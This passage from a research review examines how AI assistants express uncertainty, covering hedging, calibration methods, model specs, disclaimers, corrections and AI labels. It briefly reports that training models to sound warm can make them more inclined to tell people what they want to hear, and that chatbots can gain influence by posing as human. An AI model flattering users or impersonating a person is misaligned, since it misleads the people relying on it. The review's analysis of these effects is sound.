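In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite an answer after the model has produced it. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning serves as its confidence. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects this figure. It might divide the odds by six, which turns 90 percent (9 to 1) into 60 percent (1.5 to 1). A program then looks up hedges that readers take to mean about 60 percent, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

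Across five models, the method reduced calibration error by an average of 45 to 59 percent, depending on the dataset. The researchers also measured how much a reader who took the wording at face value would have to change their mind on learning the truth. That fell by 22 to 66 percent. The method worked better than just asking for hedges, and a correction learned on one dataset also helped on the others.

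However, the same three language models scored the hedges for the program's list and judged the rewritten answers. The gains might therefore be smaller for human readers, although Yeh and colleagues did check the models' scores against Tao's human scores. Generating 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation. There is no evidence yet that either method helps people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, better-matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate.

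### What people question in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) examines 489,283 assistant answers and the user messages that followed them. The answers came from 98,007 conversations between April 2023 and October 2025. Some were conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have theirs collected.

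In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model labelled each of these replies as a check, a challenge or an acceptance. A check asked something like "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", a challenge disputed the answer or offered a correction, and any other reply counted as an acceptance. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the check and challenge labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

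Users varied widely in how often they questioned answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable replies, users questioned at least 71 percent of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help or information were more than twice as likely to be in this group as those that began with a writing task. One possible reason is that users can see when a program still crashes, but may have no similar way to check help with a letter.

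Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, when it contained hedges. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10 percent higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 percent higher. For example, if 10 users asked for evidence for every 70 who moved on after an unhedged answer, 11 would ask after a hedged one. In conversations about technical help, users checked hedged answers more but challenged them 14 percent less, relative to accepting them, perhaps because "this might be the cause" gives them less to contradict.

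The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose participants reported more internet searches after first-person hedges. It looks much smaller in real conversations, but the logs contain only what people asked the assistant, not what they looked up elsewhere. Kim and colleagues also assigned hedges at random, whereas real assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, where users might have queried the answer anyway.

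Laboratory and field evidence differ on how often assistants hedge. The models in Yona's study wrote no hedges by default, but Biswas and Lin found expressions of uncertainty in 62 percent of Grok's answers. The laboratory prompt asked for a single sentence, while real answers are often much longer. A search for words of doubt will also count an answer as uncertain if it states its main claim plainly and then adds that prices "may vary". Experiments in which the hedge applies to the main claim may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of hedges on minor details.

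Long answers can also sound well supported without offering support. Among answers that received a suitable user reply, Biswas and Lin's software found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9 percent, but written-out web addresses in only 1.3 percent. A small manual check suggested that the software had misidentified about a third of these appeals, which still leaves many more appeals than links.

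The logs only weakly support the finding by Jones and colleagues that people grow warier of an AI after seeing its mistakes. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference came from some conversations containing more questioning throughout. Within a conversation, the estimated change in questioning after a user questioned an answer ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of 7.6 points, depending on the method. Questioning an answer also differs from learning that it was wrong, so the two studies do not directly conflict.

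None of this shows what users believed. Users "accepted" an answer if they continued without a visible objection, so the category includes people who doubted the answer and changed the subject, and people who checked it elsewhere. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so the 71 percent that users accepted may reflect misplaced trust or good answers. They also had to exclude every answer that received no reply, so someone who asks one question, believes the answer and leaves does not appear in the data.

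## What the evidence implies for assistants' style guidelines

Companies that develop AI assistants have begun to publish documents on how their models should behave, some of which cover how to express certainty. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists on writing these documents. The experiments on wording, labels and corrections can provide some guidance, although most tested single answers, while a style rule affects millions of conversations.

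### What the developers' rules ask for

The 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec listed "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's default behaviours, as Mowshowitz reported in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Developers and users could override these defaults. But Wu and colleagues found that a model that merely answers questions will still change minds.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) reasoned that expressing uncertainty can reduce the harm when a model makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful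 about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also drops most of the detailed style guidance.

In Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. They consider honesty even more important for Claude than for a person, because people need to be able to trust AI systems as the systems become more capable and influential. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that this honesty includes being "calibrated".

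Being calibrated takes more than expressing uncertainty, because a model can express too much doubt as well as too little. A model that began every answer with "I might be wrong" would be badly calibrated if it were nearly always right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A specific rule about wording would fit more naturally into OpenAI's Model Spec, but OpenAI has just removed most rules of that kind.

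A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, GPT-5's right answers sounded no surer than its wrong ones, although OpenAI had already asked for expressions of uncertainty in its 2024 draft of the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. A test of hedging would have to check whether a model hedges more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones, because simply counting hedges would reward a model that hedges at random.

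### Plain statements without "undoubtedly"

An assistant can leave out words such as "undoubtedly" without becoming less persuasive. Wu's participants changed their beliefs at least as much after plain answers as after emphatic ones, and Zhou's participants relied on both kinds equally often. These experiments used quite different tasks, so there is fairly good evidence that emphatic wording doesn't increase an AI's influence. It is less certain that emphatic wording harms an AI's credibility, because the evidence that people punish confident errors comes mostly from experiments with human witnesses and advisers.

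Banning emphatic words will do little to prevent overreliance because readers already take a plain statement as confident. A wrong answer without "undoubtedly" will probably mislead them about as much as one with it. The ban is still useful because it makes hedges stand out. If an assistant plainly states what it is sure of and hedges the rest, readers only need to notice whether a statement is hedged. Liu and Cohan found that the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge.

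A guideline also has to consider length, because people tend to trust longer answers more, even when the extra length doesn't help them spot mistakes. If a company removed every "undoubtedly" but trained its assistant to write longer answers, users could end up trusting the assistant more than before.

### Hedges on the doubtful claim

Suppose someone asks an assistant about Lake Baikal, and the assistant is sure of the lake's volume but not of how many rivers feed it. It could write, "Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes combined. I think more than 300 rivers flow into it, but I'm not sure." The reader then knows which claim to check. If the answer opened with "I'm not sure, but", the reader would have less reason to believe the claim about volume, which is well established.

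The experiments by Zhou and Steyvers give some evidence that hedges help when they appear in the answers most likely to be wrong. But in both, the hedge applied to the whole answer, so they only indirectly support hedging one claim among several.

One reason for caution is that people in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* checked less when the display marked relations within the answer. They may assume that unmarked claims are safe to trust, which would be a mistake if the model's unhedged claims are often wrong.

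The choice of hedge matters too. A guideline that accepts any hedge may achieve little, since "I believe" had no visible effect in Oba and Berger's experiment. For something nobody can know exactly, such as next week's rainfall, a range is more informative than "I'm not sure".

### What a hedge costs

To compare the benefits and drawbacks of hedging, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right. Suppose also that, as in Wu's experiment, a plain answer moves the reader 15.6 points towards its claim and a hedged answer moves the reader 10.6 points.

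The example also assumes that wrong answers change people's beliefs as much as right ones. Wu's AI was always right about the factual claims, so evidence for this assumption has to come from other studies. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites research in which inaccurate claims were as persuasive as accurate ones. In Greubel's investment experiment, the chatbot changed the share of people choosing the better fund by about 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund and by 29 when it promoted the worse one.

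If the assistant states everything plainly, the total movement is:

900 × 15.6 = 14,040 points towards the truth

100 × 15.6 = 1,560 points towards error

Now suppose that it hedges 160 answers, of which 70 are wrong and 90 are right. Each hedge removes 5 points:

70 × 5 = 350 points less towards error, a cut of 22 percent

90 × 5 = 450 points less towards the truth, a cut of 3 percent

The hedges remove 450 points of true belief and 350 points of false belief, although the percentages make them look clearly beneficial. They are worthwhile only if a point of false belief does at least 1.29 times (450 ÷ 350) as much harm as a point of true belief does good.

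The same reasoning gives a rule for a single answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *w* the harm of a point of false belief relative to the good of a point of true belief, and *d* the number of points a hedge removes. The expected benefit of hedging is *w*(1 − *p*)*d* and the expected cost is *pd*, so the assistant should hedge when:

*w* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the answer is right. The size of the effect, *d*, cancels out, so the rule is the same for strong and weak hedges. These are the thresholds for several weights:

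| Harm of false belief relative to the good of true belief | Hedge if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

Stating the wrong release date for a film probably does little more harm than stating the right one does good. Stating the wrong dose of a medicine can do far more harm, so an assistant should hedge a dose even when it is fairly sure. If the assistant could not tell which of its 1,000 answers were doubtful and hedged them all, hedging would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than 9 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

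It is optimistic to assume that a model can pick out 70 of the 100 wrong answers while hedging only a tenth of the right ones. In Steyvers's study, the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 0.77 and hedges 90 of the 900 right answers will catch only about 41 wrong ones. For the hedging to be worthwhile, false belief would then have to count at least 90 ÷ 41 = 2.2 times as much as true belief. Better calibration methods would lower this figure.

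A hedge may also weaken right and wrong answers by different amounts. If it removes *r* points from right answers and *e* points from wrong ones, the rule becomes:

*w* > (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*r* ÷ *e*)

In Kim's study, first-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.4. If hedges changed belief by the same amounts, the weight needed in the example would fall from 1.29 to 0.46. Fregosi's results, which come from puzzles that participants could not look up, would raise the weight instead.

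Counting points with a weight of 1 means the assistant should state plainly any claim that is more likely than not, even one with a 51 percent chance of being true. Forecasters avoid this problem by scoring the squared error, which is lowest on average when a person's belief equals the true probability. In the example, 90 of the 160 hedged answers are right, or 56 percent. A reader who starts at 50 ends at 65.6 after a plain answer and at 60.6 after a hedged one, which is closer to 56. For this reader, hedging is better whenever the claim is less than about 63 percent likely, the midpoint between 60.6 and 65.6. Scored by squared error, the 160 hedges are therefore worthwhile even without extra weight on false belief.

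### The case against heavy hedging

Assistants answer most ordinary questions correctly, so an extra hedge is more likely to weaken a true answer than a false one. This matters most when a reader needs to act on the answer, for instance by calling an ambulance.

Hedges also become less informative when they are frequent. In the example, 44 percent of the hedged answers are wrong, so a hedge is a good reason to check. Biswas and Lin found expressions of uncertainty in 62 percent of Grok's answers. If the assistant in the example hedged 620 of its 1,000 answers, at most 100 of those could be wrong, or 16 percent. A user who checks a few and finds no errors will learn to ignore the hedges.

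Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. Kim's participants were less willing to use the assistant when it said "I'm not sure" than when it never hedged.

These are good arguments against hedging everything, but they apply much less to hedges that reflect the model's real doubts. Selective hedging also makes the unhedged answers more reliable. In the example, 30 of the 840 unhedged answers are wrong, or 3.6 percent, compared with 10 percent when the assistant hedges nothing. A reader who notices this can safely rely more on unhedged answers, a benefit that the count of points doesn't include.

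Zhou's trivia game also suggests that people forgive unnecessary hedges more easily than confident mistakes. If this holds for real assistants, a few such hedges will do less lasting damage than a few such mistakes, but the game had too few players to justify a company-wide policy.

### Disclaimers at the foot of the page

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a reader tell them apart. At best it works like a weak hedge on every answer, and the example shows that such a hedge does more harm than good unless false beliefs have very serious consequences.

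The evidence suggests that disclaimers do not work reliably. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ChatGPT's disclaimer had no detectable effect, although a moderate effect remains possible. The paper also describes a study by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer lowered the credibility of a story among Democrats when it suited their politics but not when it didn't. Among Republicans, the pattern was reversed.

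In both experiments, people saw the disclaimer once. Regular users see the same line every day and probably stop noticing it, so its effect in practice may be even smaller. Companies may have legal reasons to keep it, but they should not count it as a way of expressing uncertainty.

More specific warnings may work better. The same paper cites work by Ecker and colleagues, who found that people relied less on misinformation after learning about its source's conflict of interest or poor record. By analogy, a chatbot's warning that "I often get page numbers wrong" might make readers check a citation they would otherwise have copied. None of these studies tested such a warning from a chatbot.

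### Corrections in the conversation

An assistant that discovers its own mistake should correct it by explaining why the claim is wrong and giving the right answer. Most of the support for this comes from non-chatbot research on retractions by the original source and on alternative explanations.

The main evidence on chatbots is Sen and Lee's experiment with Drew. Every correction followed the same steps: repeating the claim, asking for the participant's reasoning, challenging it with evidence and inviting the participant to reflect. The experiment therefore can't show which of these steps mattered, or whether a one-line correction would have worked as well.

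Guidelines on explaining "why it was wrong" should specify whether that means why the claim is false or why the assistant made the error. An assistant could write, "I was wrong about spinach. The body absorbs little of its iron, and red meat is a better source." This gives the reader a reason to drop the claim and something to believe instead. It could also explain the source of the error: "I was wrong about spinach because I sometimes repeat popular myths." Connor Desai and Reimers found no sign that explaining where an error came from makes a correction more effective, so the first explanation is a better use of the reader's attention.

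People should lose some trust in an assistant that is often wrong, so the extra trust Drew gained by correcting itself is not always a benefit. Sen and Lee cite a study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none. A company that judged corrections by how much users trusted the assistant afterwards could therefore end up rewarding mistakes. It could avoid this by measuring whether users still believe the false claim. Sen and Lee also cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures, but a visible improvement in the robot's behaviour did.

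A rule about corrections can only help if the assistant detects its mistake while the user is still there. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned fewer than a third of the answers they could have checked. Assistants would therefore need to point out their earlier mistakes without being asked, and companies would need a way to notify users who have already left.

### Warmth and tailoring

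Friendliness and personal touches may also change how persuasive an answer is, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in Britain to read about Harborview, a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the funds and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

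The arguments were the same for everyone, but the assistant's manner varied. In the warm versions, it praised the participant's questions and used emojis. In the tailored versions, it explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got a version that was both warm and tailored, and others got one that was neither.

The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell 7.2 points less when the assistant was only warm, and 7.1 points less when it was only tailored. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one. The interaction between warmth and tailoring was 11.3 points, so adding warmth to a tailored assistant made it 4.1 points more persuasive (−7.2 + 11.3).

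These effects are similar in size to the 5 points Wu found for hedging, but they are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for warmth alone runs from about −13.7 to −0.7 points. The experiment also had too few people to detect effects of this size reliably, and statistically significant differences in such experiments are often exaggerated. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read. After allowing for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but their interaction was significant.

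The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to what people decided. With each version of the assistant, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5 percent of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Every participant talked to an assistant that opposed the budget, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But the gap between the two rates suggests that the arguments had a large effect.

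A company therefore cannot make its assistant less influential just by making its tone neutral. Accuracy is a better reason to be careful with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that training language models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. A friendliness guideline could then lead to more wrong answers, and so to more answers that need a hedge.

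### What an AI label is for

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

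An AI label will probably not make readers discount an argument much, since Gallegos and colleagues found almost no difference between an AI label and no label. Labels can also lower the ratings of accurate text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation* cites studies in which people thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. A label is therefore a poor substitute for a hedge or a correction, which can target the claims that are doubtful or wrong.

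Disclosure matters more when a chatbot would otherwise pretend to be a person. The experiment by Ballot and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can gain influence by posing as a human, and requiring disclosure removes that advantage.

People also struggle to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In a study by Heppell and colleagues, cited in the same paper, participants were only 59 percent accurate at detecting AI-generated misinformation about the war in Ukraine, and they tended to think a human had written it. Even if labels do little to change the effect of each comment, people need them, or machine-readable marks, to tell whether a hundred similar comments come from a hundred people or from one person with a chatbot.
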